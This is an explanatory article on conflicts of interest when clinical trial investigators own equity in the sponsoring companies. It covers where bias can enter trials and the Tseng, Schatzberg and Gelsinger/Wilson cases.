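# Investigators holding equity in the companies whose products they test

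## Equity stakes and the judgments a product test depends on

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or other treatment on people to find out whether it works and what harm it does. A company usually needs good trial results before it can sell a new drug. The doctors and scientists who run the trials sometimes own part of the company whose product they are testing.

An investigator runs or helps to run such a test, and the principal investigator leads it. The sponsor is the person, company or institution that takes overall responsibility for starting and managing the trial. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing trial protocols, points out that the sponsor need not fund the trial. A company that initiates a trial is generally its sponsor. When an academic initiates one, the sponsor is often the academic's university or hospital,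 though sometimes the academic is both investigator and sponsor.

Equity is an ownership share in a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's. It can be stock, a founder's stake or stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a price agreed in advance. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the compiled rules of US agencies, counts options as equity along with ownership. A royalty is a payment for each sale of a product or use of a patent, and it gives the recipient no ownership of the company. A consulting fee is a payment for advice.

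The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. In research, the primary interests are valid results and the welfare of participants. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The chapter concentrates on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and does not claim that money corrupts people more than ambition does. The Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, a teaching text for researchers, treats a conflict as a feature of the person's situation, so having one does not imply wrongdoing.

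### How investigators come to own shares

An investigator can come to hold equity through a patent. Before 1980, the US federal government held the patents on discoveries it had paid for, and companies licensed very few of them. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year allowed universities and other institutions to patent and license such discoveries, and universities generally share the proceeds with the scientists responsible, as the Institute of Medicine's *Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2009) explains. A scientist can also found a company based on the patent and keep a stake in it. She may then be the person who best knows how to give the treatment safely. For that reason, the National Academies accept that an inventor may sometimes have to help design an early trial, but they want such cases to be exceptional.

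Some investigators hold equity in companies they did not found. A young company with little cash can pay its scientific advisers in options. The sponsor's own scientists may receive stock as part of their pay. Any investigator can also buy shares in a listed company.

The available counts of financial ties to companies are old. A 2006 national survey of department chairs at US medical schools and large teaching hospitals, cited by the Institute of Medicine, found that 9 percent had founded a company and 27 percent sat on a scientific advisory board. Boyd and Bero found in disclosures at the University of California at San Francisco that by 1999 about 8 percent of principal investigators had reported a personal financial tie to the sponsor of a particular project. Equity was less common in those relationships (14 percent) than speaking, consulting or board positions (about a third each).

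### What a result is worth to a shareholder

Suppose an investigator owns 1% of a small company with a single product in trials. The company is worth $100 million after a positive trial, meaning one whose main result supports the product by the trial's own criterion, and $20 million after a negative one. Her stake is worth $1 million if the trial is positive and $200,000 if it is negative, so the result makes an $800,000 difference to her. A colleague who has already earned a $50,000 consulting fee keeps the same amount whatever the result.

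In general the difference is the fraction she owns multiplied by the gap between the two company values. The same invented company gives these figures for other arrangements:

| Arrangement (all numbers invented) | After a positive trial | After a negative trial | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the shares | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Option to buy 1% at a price that values the company at $50 million | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
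| 2% royalty on first-year sales of $30 million, or of nothing | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Consulting fee already earned | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

In the same example, a single debatable choice that raises the chance of a positive trial by five percentage points is worth an expected $40,000 (5% of $800,000) to the shareholder and nothing to the colleague with the fee.

US rules make the same distinction. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, defines compensation affected by the outcome of a study as compensation that could be higher for a favourable result than for an unfavourable one, and gives equity and royalties as examples. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed disclosure rules in 1994, it also listed an investigator's patent in the tested product. A European document, the *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations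 and industry*, rates shares and share options as a great risk for the same reason. For ordinary research payments, *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* (Breault and Knafl, 2020) quotes federal guidance that favours a fixed fee, with the total agreed in advance at fair market value.

The contrast is less clear in practice. A consultant who hopes for another contract next year also has a financial interest in the result, and the National Academies treat a long, close relationship as a risk in its own right. They also cite research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions. A shareholder who must keep her shares for a decade, meanwhile, has a reason to be careful, because she stands to lose money if the product later fails in ordinary use. Some respondents in surveys that the Institute of Medicine reviewed similarly expected an investigator with more money at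 stake to do a better job. That argument is much weaker if the investigator can sell her shares soon after the result comes out.

### Where judgment enters a trial

An equity stake can affect a result only through decisions the investigator is free to make. The National Academies describe a principal investigator's decisions as innumerable and often hidden. Trials have some standard defences, each of which covers some decisions and leaves others open. Blinding keeps participants, carers or assessors from knowing which treatment each participant receives. Preregistration puts the trial's main outcomes and methods on a public registry before the first participant joins. An independent safety board, also called a data monitoring committee, reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial.

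The comparator is the treatment that the other group receives, such as a placebo, an older drug or usual care. If the trial gives an older drug at too low a dose, the new product will look more effective than it is. If the dose is too high, the older drug causes more side effects and the new product looks safer, as Hróbjartsson and colleagues explain. Breault and Knafl cite work by Rochon and colleagues, who found that where the doses did not match, the study drug usually had the higher one. Blinding does not correct an unfair comparison, because it only hides who is in which group. Preregistration discloses the choice of comparator without ensuring that it is a good one. That depends on competent people reading the protocol, and they do not always act on what they see. In one study of hypothetical choices, about half the doctors would have enrolled a patient in a trial whose comparator they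 considered inappropriate.

The choice of outcome differs from these other judgments in that a registry can reveal a later change. If an investigator registers survival at one year and then reports tumour shrinkage at three months, readers can find the switch by comparing the report with the registry entry. The Institute of Medicine describes a pivotal trial of the arthritis drug celecoxib whose published report gave only six-month outcomes, although the protocol called for a longer trial. Registration cannot correct for a flattering outcome chosen at the start, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues report that the primary outcomes in registries often differ from those in the protocols.

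Next the investigator decides who enters the trial, and narrow eligibility criteria can select the patients most likely to do well. An investigator who knows which treatment the next participant will get can also steer sicker people towards the comparator, so well-run trials conceal the allocation sequence until after enrolment. Neither concealment nor blinding controls how investigators ask patients to take part. Investigators often recruit their own patients, who may find it hard to refuse. Breault and Knafl quote an investigator who hesitated even to mention a trial that meant withdrawing asthma medicine, because he feared that stable patients would agree simply because he had asked. An ethics committee can review the consent form, but it does not usually observe the conversation.

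An assessor must also decide whether the product caused each adverse event, which is any harm to a participant during a trial, whatever its cause. A heart attack in a 70-year-old could be due to the drug or to age. Blinding helps a good deal, since an assessor who does not know who received the product cannot excuse it selectively. But it does not protect against an assessor who is too ready to call every event in both groups a coincidence, and it fails when the product's effects reveal who received it.

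The Office of Research Integrity has an invented teaching case about this problem. A scientist founds a company with her university to develop a memory drug, then runs the double-blind trial herself on adolescents with learning disabilities. The treated students improve so dramatically that everyone thinks they know who is on the drug. About three months in, some participants have spells of sweating and confusion, which turn out to be caused by low blood sugar. The safety board first recommends frequent meals. After one participant falls into a coma, it stops the trial despite objections from the teachers and an appeal from the university's president. Safety boards depend on the reports they receive, and this one could act only because teachers and investigators had reported the early episodes.

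The decision to stop a trial also affects estimates of efficacy. Early results fluctuate, so an investigator who can end a trial at a high point will tend to overstate the benefit, while one who continues despite a warning exposes participants to harm. Stopping rules written in advance limit both problems. Hróbjartsson and colleagues ask protocols to state who sees the interim results and who makes the final decision, because a board that only advises leaves that decision to someone else. The National Academies add that board members need to be independent. A shareholder can also profit directly by trading on interim information. Breault and Knafl note that courts have convicted physician-investigators of insider trading for trades made after receiving confidential reports of adverse events.

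Researchers also have to choose which participants to count, how to handle missing data, and which subgroups to examine. Fixing the statistical plan before seeing the data removes many of these choices, and a blinded analyst cannot favour one group. Neither measure helps outsiders much if they cannot access the data. According to the Institute of Medicine, even the investigators in some industry-supported trials lacked full access and relied almost entirely on company statisticians. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* responded by requiring a second analysis by an independent academic statistician whenever only the sponsor's staff had done the first.

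Safeguards are weakest at the last stage, publication. A registry can show that a trial took place and was never published, but somebody still has to write it up. Hróbjartsson and colleagues report that of 326 trial protocols approved by ethics committees in 2012, 70 (21%) were still unpublished ten years later. Results had been posted in a registry for 84% of industry-sponsored trials, against 16% of investigator-sponsored ones. The missing papers are mostly ones that nobody submitted, rather than ones that journals rejected. Authors also choose how to word their conclusions, and no blinding procedure or registry entry governs that choice. Yank and colleagues, whose work the Institute of Medicine describes, looked at 49 pooled analyses of blood-pressure drug trials by authors with financial ties to a single company. The results favoured the company's drug in 27 of them, and the written conclusions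 did so in 45.

### Stake, error and cause

A case involving an investigator who holds shares can raise three factual claims, each needing different evidence: that the investigator had a stake, that a judgment was wrong, and that the stake caused the error. Share records, patents and company filings can establish the stake. Showing that a judgment was wrong requires the protocol, the raw data, an independent reanalysis or a later and better trial. Proving both does not prove that the stake caused the error, because investigators often have a stake without making an error, and those without shares also make mistakes.

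Causation is much harder to establish, because it depends on what the same person would have decided without the shares. The National Academies consider it usually impossible for outsiders to establish motive, since research involves many small decisions and a good number of them are close calls. The problem is worse with founders, because a scientist's belief in her discovery can lead her both to start a company and to read ambiguous data hopefully. The stake and the error can therefore share a cause without either producing the other. Pride and career ambition can also bias judgments in the same direction as the money. Comparisons across many trials can show whether financial ties and favourable results go together on average, but they cannot show what happened in a particular trial. The Institute of Medicine found little direct evidence that industry sponsorship had led researchers to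 skew results deliberately, but it did find multiple cases in which sponsors withheld important results.

Conflict-of-interest policies apply to the financial interest itself, without requiring proof that it influenced anyone's judgment, because most people who rely on a trial cannot assess the investigators' decisions, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The National Academies make this point in reply to investigators who say that people should judge their decisions and not their finances.

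An investigator may not know that a stake has influenced a judgment. One who sincerely believes in a drug may in good faith record an ambiguous heart attack as unrelated to it. Another may record the same thing while knowing that the drug probably caused the heart attack. Blinding works well against sincere bias, but deliberate misreporting calls for audits that compare the trial's records with the patients' charts. Because people can deceive themselves, the Office of Research Integrity holds that those with a conflict should never decide for themselves whether to disclose it. The National Academies say that deliberate distortion for the sake of a share price is no longer mainly a conflict of interest and may amount to scientific misconduct or malpractice.

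## Physicians who founded the company whose drug they tested: Tseng and Schatzberg

Outsiders can rarely tell whether money or sincere belief shaped a founder's judgment, but other doctors can test the drug. Scheffer Tseng, an eye doctor, reported in 1985 that a vitamin A ointment relieved dry eye. Alan Schatzberg, a psychiatrist, thought the abortion drug mifepristone could treat psychotic depression. Each helped found a company around his drug, and later, larger trials did not support either man's claim.

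### Tseng's ointment

Tseng was a fellow, a doctor in advanced specialist training, at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, a Harvard-affiliated hospital. In severe dry eye, the mucus-producing cells on the eye's surface can disappear, and the remaining cells can become flat and hardened, more like skin. Tseng thought tretinoin, a form of vitamin A, could reverse this change.

His paper, *Topical retinoid treatment for various dry-eye disorders* (1985), covered 22 patients who still had symptoms despite the strongest conventional treatment they could tolerate. Only six had keratoconjunctivitis sicca, the ordinary form of dry eye. Nine had Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe reaction that can scar the eye, and the other seven had dry eye from a scarring disease, drugs, surgery or radiation. All 22 improved, according to the paper, and samples of surface cells showed the tissue returning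 to normal.

The paper's abstract describes no control group, which makes the perfect success rate hard to interpret. Patients who enter a study when their symptoms are at their worst tend to improve somewhat whatever the treatment, and any ointment moistens the eye. Success was also loosely defined. By the abstract's definition, it meant improvement in symptoms, visual acuity, a staining test or a test of tear production. If each of these four measures had an independent 50% chance of improving without treatment, about 94% of untreated patients would improve on at least one (1 − 0.5⁴). Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be high.

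Tseng's supervisor was Kenneth Kenyon, an associate professor at Harvard. According to *Eye Researcher Takes Leave*, Masters's report in Harvard's student newspaper, the two men helped to organise Spectra Pharmaceutical Services, which made the ointment, while Tseng was giving it to patients. Both had trained under A. Edward Maumenee at Johns Hopkins, and Maumenee later became Spectra's chairman and largest shareholder. Kenyon and Maumenee, the people best placed to question Tseng's results, therefore had stakes in the company.

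*Interesting Conflicts*, an editorial in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, relayed the *Boston Globe*'s findings, putting Tseng's stake at $3.4 million and Kenyon's at $340,000. Masters, also citing the *Globe*, reports that the family gained more than $1 million from the stock. Kenyon gave up his own profits after a Medical School inquiry found that they represented a conflict of interest.

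The *Globe* also alleged that Tseng had violated federal drug regulations by giving the ointment to almost 300 patients, far more than the 22 in the 1985 paper. It alleged that he had not properly informed the patients about the drug and had written misleading reports that exaggerated its benefits. The editorial stated as fact that he had exaggerated his results to raise the value of his shares, but its only evidence for this motive was his stake and the alleged exaggeration.

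The official inquiries had narrower findings. Daniel Tosteson, the dean of the Medical School, said that the research had involved a significant conflict of interest, and that its safeguards against bias and Kenyon's supervision had been insufficient. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, blamed a failure to follow the reporting rules, which had left the school unaware of Tseng's financial interest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, also concluded that the hospital had run the study improperly and wanted the patients reviewed, as *Science* reported in *Hospital faulted for dry eye study* (1989). Kenyon stepped down from his administrative posts at the hospital while two congressional committees and several medical schools were still investigating. Harvard adopted one of the country's strictest conflict-of-interest policies in 1990.

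### The ointment against a placebo

Soong, Martin and colleagues published the larger of the two later tests, *Topical retinoid therapy for squamous metaplasia of various ocular surface disorders* (1988), three years after Tseng's paper. Their double-blind trial compared 0.01% tretinoin ointment, one of the two strengths Tseng had used, with a placebo at several centres. Neither Tseng nor Kenyon was an author. In patients with ordinary dry eye, the ointment did no better than the placebo.

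The result was slightly different for patients with scarring diseases, who had made up much of Tseng's original group. At one place on the surface of the eye, the hardening of the cells reversed more often with the drug than with the placebo, a statistically significant difference, but symptoms and other clinical signs did not improve. Tseng may have been partly right about the drug's effect on the tissue but wrong about its benefit to patients, although one significant difference among several comparisons can also arise by chance.

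Incomplete follow-up also weakened the trial. It enrolled 161 patients, but the final analysis covered only the 116 with at least four to eight months of follow-up, leaving out 45 (28%). Their absence would have hidden some benefit from the drug if patients who were doing badly on the placebo left more often than others, but it would have made the drug look better than it was if patients left because the ointment irritated their eyes.

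Gilbard, Huang and colleagues (1989), in *Open-label Crossover Study of Vitamin A Ointment as a Treatment for Keratoconjunctivitis*, then tested the ointment in 11 patients with ordinary dry eye. Each patient tried both the ointment and a placebo, and so served as his or her own comparison. The ointment was no better than the placebo at increasing tears or reducing damage to the eye's surface. Seven patients preferred the placebo, two preferred the vitamin A and two had no preference. Eleven patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit. But the results did not favour the ointment even though the study was open-label, or unblinded, and hopes for a new drug usually push unblinded results in its favour.

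*Ties That Bind*, a Reason magazine article complaining that critics keep citing the same few scandals, accepts that the ointment failed but says it caused no harm. The only side effects Soong and colleagues saw were inflammation of the eyelids and eye surface, which cleared up when patients reduced or stopped the drug. But their trial was supervised and used the weaker of Tseng's two strengths, so it cannot show that none of his almost 300 patients were harmed. If the allegation about consent is true, his patients were wronged even if the ointment did not hurt them.

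Although one ointment failed, vitamin A may still help dry eyes. The American Academy of Ophthalmology summarises a later randomised study of 150 patients, in which drops containing a different compound, retinyl palmitate, improved blurred vision, tear production and the surface cells more than artificial tears alone. All the patients used artificial tears four times a day, but the vitamin A group also used its own drops four times a day, so extra moisture may account for part of the difference.

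### Schatzberg and Corcept

Schatzberg chaired the psychiatry department at Stanford University. People with psychotic depression have delusions or hallucinations as well as severe depression. Schatzberg's group suspected that too much cortisol, a stress hormone, caused the psychosis. Mifepristone ends pregnancies by blocking the hormone progesterone, but it also blocks one of cortisol's receptors.

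Schatzberg describes the company's origins in *Response to Allegations and Call for Open Discussion of Pharmaceutical Funding*. His group studied the drug from 1995 to 1997, and Stanford applied for a patent on its use in psychotic depression. When the university could not find a drug company to take a licence, he and his colleagues founded Corcept Therapeutics to develop the treatment. He told Psychiatric News, in *Schatzberg Met Disclosure Requirements, Stanford Says*, that the politics of abortion had helped keep other companies away. If so, there may have been no trial without a conflicted founder.

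In June 2008 Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, questioned Stanford about Schatzberg's finances. Grassley had already written to almost two dozen universities about some 30 physicians. In his letter to Stanford, printed in the Congressional Record (2008), he cited the shareholding from Schatzberg's own filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. At the end of January 2008 Schatzberg held 2,438,749 Corcept shares and had sole voting power over 2,738,749.

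Grassley valued the stake at over $6 million, using the closing price of $2.24 on 12 June. That value is correct only for the larger number of shares. At the same price, the shares Schatzberg reported holding were worth about $5.5 million, and by the end of July, when the price was $1.86, they were worth about $4.5 million. In August 2005 he had sold 15,597 shares for a profit of $109,179, or exactly $7 a share, so the price then was at least $7. At that price, his 2008 holding would have been worth at least $17 million.

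The sale came a few months after Schatzberg began enrolling patients in an NIH-funded trial of mifepristone, planned for about 100 people. Stanford's rules did not require him to report the sale, and the top band on its annual disclosure form was "over $100,000", so holdings of $150,000 and $5 million would be reported the same way. Grassley argued that the university could not manage a conflict of interest without knowing its size. Stanford replied that Schatzberg had separately disclosed the actual value in writing and that the filings were public.

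Some of Grassley's other charges were weak, and they concerned payments that were tiny compared with Schatzberg's shares. He had accused Schatzberg of failing to report a 2007 payment from Eli Lilly, but his staff later admitted that this was wrong. Grassley (2008), in *PAYMENTS TO PHYSICIANS*, corrected the record and accepted that a disputed 2004 payment from Lilly appeared to have been disclosed. He still questioned a $22,000 payment from Johnson & Johnson, because Schatzberg had reported less than $10,000 from its subsidiary in each of the two academic years that could have included it.

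Stanford's defence is hard to reconcile with the dates. The university said that Schatzberg had no financial interest in the drug before the patent was issued, which according to his letter happened at the end of 2000. But CBS News reported that Corcept was founded in 1998, and a co-founder would normally have had an interest in the company's main drug from the start.

### How far Schatzberg stayed out of the research

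Stanford also said that Schatzberg had not managed or conducted any research on human subjects involving mifepristone. Grassley compared this statement with the published record. Schatzberg was the last-named author, usually the senior researcher, on a 2002 paper about a trial in 30 patients with psychotic depression. Corcept and the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of NIH, supported that trial. Public trial registries listed him as principal investigator of the NIH-funded trial that began in 2005 and as study director of a phase 3 trial, one of the large, late trials on which regulators base approval.

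A second paper, from 2006, stated that Schatzberg had played no direct role in recruiting, assessing or following up the patients, or in analysing the data. Yet he was the principal investigator on three of the grants that funded the work, and NIH policy made principal investigators responsible for day-to-day management. Grassley asked how Schatzberg could supervise research from which he had withdrawn.

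Schatzberg answered that he had designed the study before the conflict arose, obtained the funding and helped write the paper, but had stayed out of the mifepristone part of the work. He wrote that NIMH had agreed to this arrangement and that NIH had audited it. By his account, he took no part in analyzing the data or making decisions about individual patients, where an investigator who hopes for a good result can do a lot of damage, but he still helped decide how to describe the results. His explanation does not cover the 2002 trial.

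Critics mainly argued that the early studies claimed too much. The 2002 trial was open-label and had no placebo group, so patients and doctors knew that everyone was receiving the drug, and psychiatric ratings are especially sensitive to that knowledge. *STANFORD, SCHATZBERG and CORCEPT THERAPEUTICS* (2008), a post on a blog critical of commercial influence in medicine, accused Schatzberg of "exaggerated and self-serving claims for his corporation's drug". Schatzberg replied to his critics in general that all the studies had passed peer review and that other scientists could examine the published results. Although peer reviewers can object to overstated wording, their approval does not correct for the lack of a placebo group.

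In August 2008 Schatzberg stepped down as leader of the NIH-funded mifepristone project, according to The Scientist's *Psychiatry researcher steps down*. He said he was withdrawing temporarily because of the senator's concerns, and he continued to deny any impropriety.

### Corcept's phase 3 trials

By the time Grassley wrote to Stanford, Corcept had already announced, in 2006 and 2007, that three placebo-controlled phase 3 trials of the drug in psychotic depression had missed their main goals. In the third, patients with more of the drug in their blood had done better. That evidence was weaker than it seemed, because blood levels depend not only on the dose but also on a patient's body and habits, which may themselves affect recovery. The company nevertheless designed a fourth trial around a higher dose, and stopped it in 2014 after an interim analysis indicated that success was unlikely.

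In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration approved mifepristone for a different use, controlling high blood sugar in certain adults with Cushing's syndrome, a disease in which the body makes too much cortisol. So Schatzberg's group was right that the drug could block cortisol's effects in patients, but the trials did not confirm its claim that this would relieve psychotic depression.

The approval also affected equity and royalties differently. Stanford's patent covered only psychotic depression and Alzheimer's disease, and the university told Psychiatric News that it received nothing for other uses. But a Corcept shareholder could profit from the Cushing's approval even though the original idea had failed.

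### What a failed trial says about the founder

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, and most of the people who believed in them were not corrupt. A later negative trial is therefore weak evidence that the founder was dishonest or careless, though it is good evidence about the drug.

A drug's failure is only weak evidence that its founder's judgment was biased, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 founders have promising early results. Half judged their data carefully, and 70% of their drugs later fail. The other half let hope or money bias their judgment, and 85% of their drugs fail. Of the 155 failures, 85 are in the second group, so someone who knows only that a founder's drug failed should raise the probability that the founder's judgment was biased from 50% to about 55%.

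The founder's conduct before the result came in is more informative. In Tseng's case, NIH and Harvard found fault with how the study was run and supervised, and those problems would have been faults even if the ointment had worked. They make a biased judgment more likely, but they do not show that he would have acted differently without the shares. The evidence against Schatzberg is weaker. His early claims rested on small studies, and he withdrew from the research less completely than Stanford suggested, but neither Grassley's letters nor the failed trials showed that he had mishandled data.

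Corcept's phase 3 trials are also evidence that a financial stake does not determine a trial's result. The company ran the trials itself and had a great deal to gain from a positive outcome, but it reported repeated failures in trials where patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo and regulators would have examined the data before any approval.

Such a check can come too late for investors and for the first patients. Tseng treated almost 300 people, and his family took more than $1 million out of the stock. Schatzberg's only sale in Grassley's letter came before the phase 3 failures, but it was equal to less than 1% of the shares he still held in 2008, so he bore most of the loss when the price fell.

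## The death of Jesse Gelsinger and James Wilson's stake in Genovo

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, died in September 1999 in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). His was the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene therapy. The researchers who ran the trial were accused of having understated a danger. The trial's sponsor, James Wilson, directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and had helped to found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries.

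### The disease, the virus and the rising doses

Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) is a liver enzyme that the body needs to dispose of ammonia, a toxic product of breaking down protein. A boy born with no working enzyme usually falls into a coma within days. According to Steinbrook's textbook chapter *The Gelsinger Case*, only about half of those born with OTC deficiency live to the age of five without a liver transplant. People with a partial deficiency can often manage on a low-protein diet and drugs. Gelsinger's deficiency was partial because only some of his cells carried the faulty gene. He took 32 pills a day, according to the teaching case *Ethical Considerations in Phase I studies*. In December 1998 he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator, but recovered without apparent lasting harm.

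Wilson wanted to put a working copy of the gene into patients' liver cells. His main partner was Mark Batshaw, a paediatrician who had helped develop the standard drug treatment. They carried the gene in an adenovirus, a kind of cold virus, from which they had removed genes so that it could not multiply. A virus used to carry a gene into cells is called a vector.

*Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) describes the animal work. In mice, the first version of the vector corrected the defect almost completely for a few weeks to a month. In monkeys, the highest dose caused severe liver damage and a clotting disorder, and the animals died or had to be euthanized. The team then built two newer versions, used the third in the trial, and set the top human dose at one seventeenth of the dose that had killed the monkeys. Wilson writes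 that the team believed this gave a safety margin of 100 to 1,000 times. Most of that margin therefore rested on the belief that the third version was much less toxic than the first, as it had been in mice. Baboons that received the trial's top dose had only minor, temporary abnormalities.

The trial was a phase 1 study, an early test to find a safe dose in people. The researchers did not expect participants to benefit. They planned six groups of three or four people, with each group receiving about three times the dose of the one before, from 2 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight up to 600 billion. This design protects participants only if the researchers report early reactions accurately and stop when their own rules require it.

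The team first considered treating dying newborns but chose adults with mild disease instead, partly because parents of a dying baby can hardly refuse, and partly because doctors would struggle to tell the treatment's harms from the effects of the disease. Arthur Caplan, a prominent Penn bioethicist, supported the change. He was a member of Wilson's department, and an outside panel later criticised that arrangement because it did not let him give independent advice. An NIH advisory committee approved the plan in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, after some members had objected to putting mildly ill people at risk and to infusing so much virus straight into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to use a vein elsewhere, but the FDA later asked them to go back to the liver, and nobody told the committee.

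### 13 to 17 September 1999

Gelsinger was the 18th participant and the second to receive the top dose. The first to receive it, a 19-year-old woman, had only a fever, flu-like symptoms and temporary laboratory abnormalities. On 13 September the team ran a catheter from Gelsinger's groin to the artery that feeds the liver and infused 38 trillion virus particles over two hours.

About 18 hours after the infusion, Gelsinger's mental state changed and he became jaundiced. The team had seen neither reaction in the other 17 participants. Inflammation spread through his body, his blood clotted abnormally, and his organs failed one after another. He died on 17 September, 98 hours after the infusion.

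The autopsy and later studies pointed to an overwhelming immune reaction to the virus. An NIH report suggested that the dose had saturated the liver and spilled over into other organs, including the bone marrow. It remains unclear why Gelsinger reacted so much worse than the woman who received the same dose. Wilson told Scientific American, in *Gene therapy* (2009), that an earlier infection with a similar virus might have primed Gelsinger's immune system, but that no blood from before the treatment remained to test this.

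### What the Genovo shares were worth

Wilson helped found Genovo in 1992, while he was at the University of Michigan, and Penn recruited him the next year. By 1999 the company was paying his institute more than $4 million a year, a substantial part of its budget. Steinbrook reports that Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo in nonvoting shares, while Penn owned 3.2%. Wilson puts his own holding at less than 30%.

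Wilson at first denied that his stake in Genovo gave him a conflict of interest in the OTC trial. He argued that Genovo did not sponsor the trial or pay directly for its conduct, and that such a rare disease offered little profit. But the gene-delivery method could be worth far more than the OTC treatment itself. *Washington Post* reporters found that Genovo had raised tens of millions of dollars from companies interested in delivering genes to the liver and lungs, and that Wilson had called OTC deficiency the perfect disease for testing delivery to the liver. In his 2009 article, he accepted that a successful trial could have raised Genovo's value.

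Estimates of Wilson's stake differ by more than a factor of two. The lower one, $13.5 million, comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of August 2000, when Targeted Genetics, a Seattle company, agreed to buy Genovo with its own stock. Penn's share was worth about $1.4 million. Both amounts imply a price of about $45 million for the whole company ($13.5 million divided by 30%, or $1.4 million divided by 3.2%), so $13.5 million is probably close to what the deal promised Wilson on paper. Wilson says he made far less, and he may well be right, because the price of Targeted Genetics stock later collapsed. Steinbrook writes that the sum Wilson received is not known.

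The higher estimate, $28.5 million to $33 million, comes from the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson, in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010). She used internal Penn papers that a whistleblower had passed to the Gelsinger family's side during their lawsuit. A December 1994 memo set out how many shares James Wilson was to hold and the terms on which Biogen, a larger biotechnology company, had bought into Genovo. The estimate values his shares on those terms. If he held about 30% of Genovo at that time, the whole company would have been worth $95 million to $110 million. The estimate could be too high, because one investor's price for a minority stake in a private company does not show that anyone would have paid as much for his nonvoting shares.

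The two estimates value the holding at dates more than five years apart. The 1994 figure is the better guide to what Penn thought was at stake when it approved the arrangement. The 2000 figure came after Gelsinger's death and the suspension of the institute's trials, neither of which is likely to have raised the price. Neither estimate shows how much the OTC trial itself could have changed the holding's value. For example, if a good result had raised the value of a $45 million company by 10%, Wilson's 30% stake would have gained $1.35 million.

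### Penn's committee and its conditions

In December 1994 Penn's technology transfer office, which handles the university's patents and licences, asked the medical center's Conflict of Interest Standing Committee to review Wilson's role in Genovo. According to the minutes of the committee's meeting on 6 February 1995, which Steinbrook quotes, members worried that Wilson's several roles would clash with his duties to Penn and create conflicts for the medical school when it allocated resources or applied its ethical policies. They asked how he could assure the university that he would not have a conflict of interest when his decisions could affect Genovo, Biogen or his own patents.

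The draft minutes also recorded that someone asked, more than four years before Gelsinger's death, how Wilson and Penn could avoid liability "if a patient died" from a product made or studied at the university. The final minutes omitted the question, which may have been legal caution or ordinary editing.

The discussion went on through the spring, with a second meeting in March, comments from a university lawyer in April and a memo from a law professor in May. On 29 June 1995 the vice provost for research, Barry Cooperman, sent Wilson the terms. By Wilson's account, he had to:

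- keep his holding below 30% and in nonvoting shares
- take no formal job at Genovo and no seat on its scientific advisory board
- give up the inventor's share of royalties on Genovo products that Penn would otherwise have paid him
- work under the supervision of two oversight committees
- let participants in the institute's trials know in writing about the financial interest.

Wilson kept the shares because the committee chose to limit his control over the company rather than end his financial interest in it. The committee thought that his research might lead to important medical advances. Penn also had money at stake, because it owned shares in Genovo and a significant part of the new investment in the company was to fund research in Wilson's laboratory. Fretwell Wilson points out that Penn could have made Wilson sell his shares, or could have signed the research contract directly with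 Biogen, without involving Genovo.

Wilson calls the restrictions aggressive by the standards of the time, but taking away his vote did not change his incentive, because a nonvoting share gains as much from a good trial as a voting one. Giving up royalties did remove one payment that depended on the outcome. But most of the conditions limited his power at Genovo, while the decisions that could hurt a participant were made at Penn.

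The trial team did separate some of those roles. Wilson stayed away from participants, and Batshaw kept out of the formal consent process because he might be treating the same patients. Steven Raper, a surgeon, became principal investigator and took the lead in explaining the trial to participants. Wilson still helped to design the trial and change its protocol, and he analysed the results. The FDA noted in its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) that he had also attended meetings about prospective participants and signed the federal form that made him an investigator. It held him responsible for every aspect of the study, regardless of what he had delegated.

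### The ammonia level

FDA inspectors examined the institute's records between 30 November 1999 and 19 January 2000, and two days later the agency suspended all the institute's trials. Penn answered in February. *Penn denies major lapses in gene study* (2000), an article in the student newspaper The Daily Pennsylvanian, reports that the institute admitted some breaches but called them minor and denied that they had caused Gelsinger's death. The FDA rejected that defence in March and set out its detailed case against Wilson in November, in its *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000).

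One charge was that Gelsinger should not have received the vector. The protocol required an ammonia level below 70 micromoles per litre. The FDA found readings of 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. (The FDA blacked out participants' names, but Wilson discusses this allegation as one about Gelsinger.) The limit was originally 50. The team raised it to 70 in a revised protocol but left the increase off the list of changes it gave the ethics committee.

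Wilson replies that ammonia levels fluctuate widely in this disease and that the protocol did not specify when the reading had to be below the limit. Gelsinger's level had been acceptable when he enrolled three months earlier. Wilson says the clinicians judged the later readings medically unimportant and went ahead. The FDA answered that in a condition that can change suddenly, the readings closest to the infusion matter most. The FDA's argument is stronger, because the two readings were 63% and 30% over the limit and the earliest versions of the protocol had required an acceptable level "at the time of the study".

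Penn's statement, *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA* (2000), said that no evidence linked the ammonia to Gelsinger's death and that the FDA had not claimed any link. When asked in 2009 whether the ammonia had played a role, Wilson said he did not think so, but that "things are rarely proven in biology".

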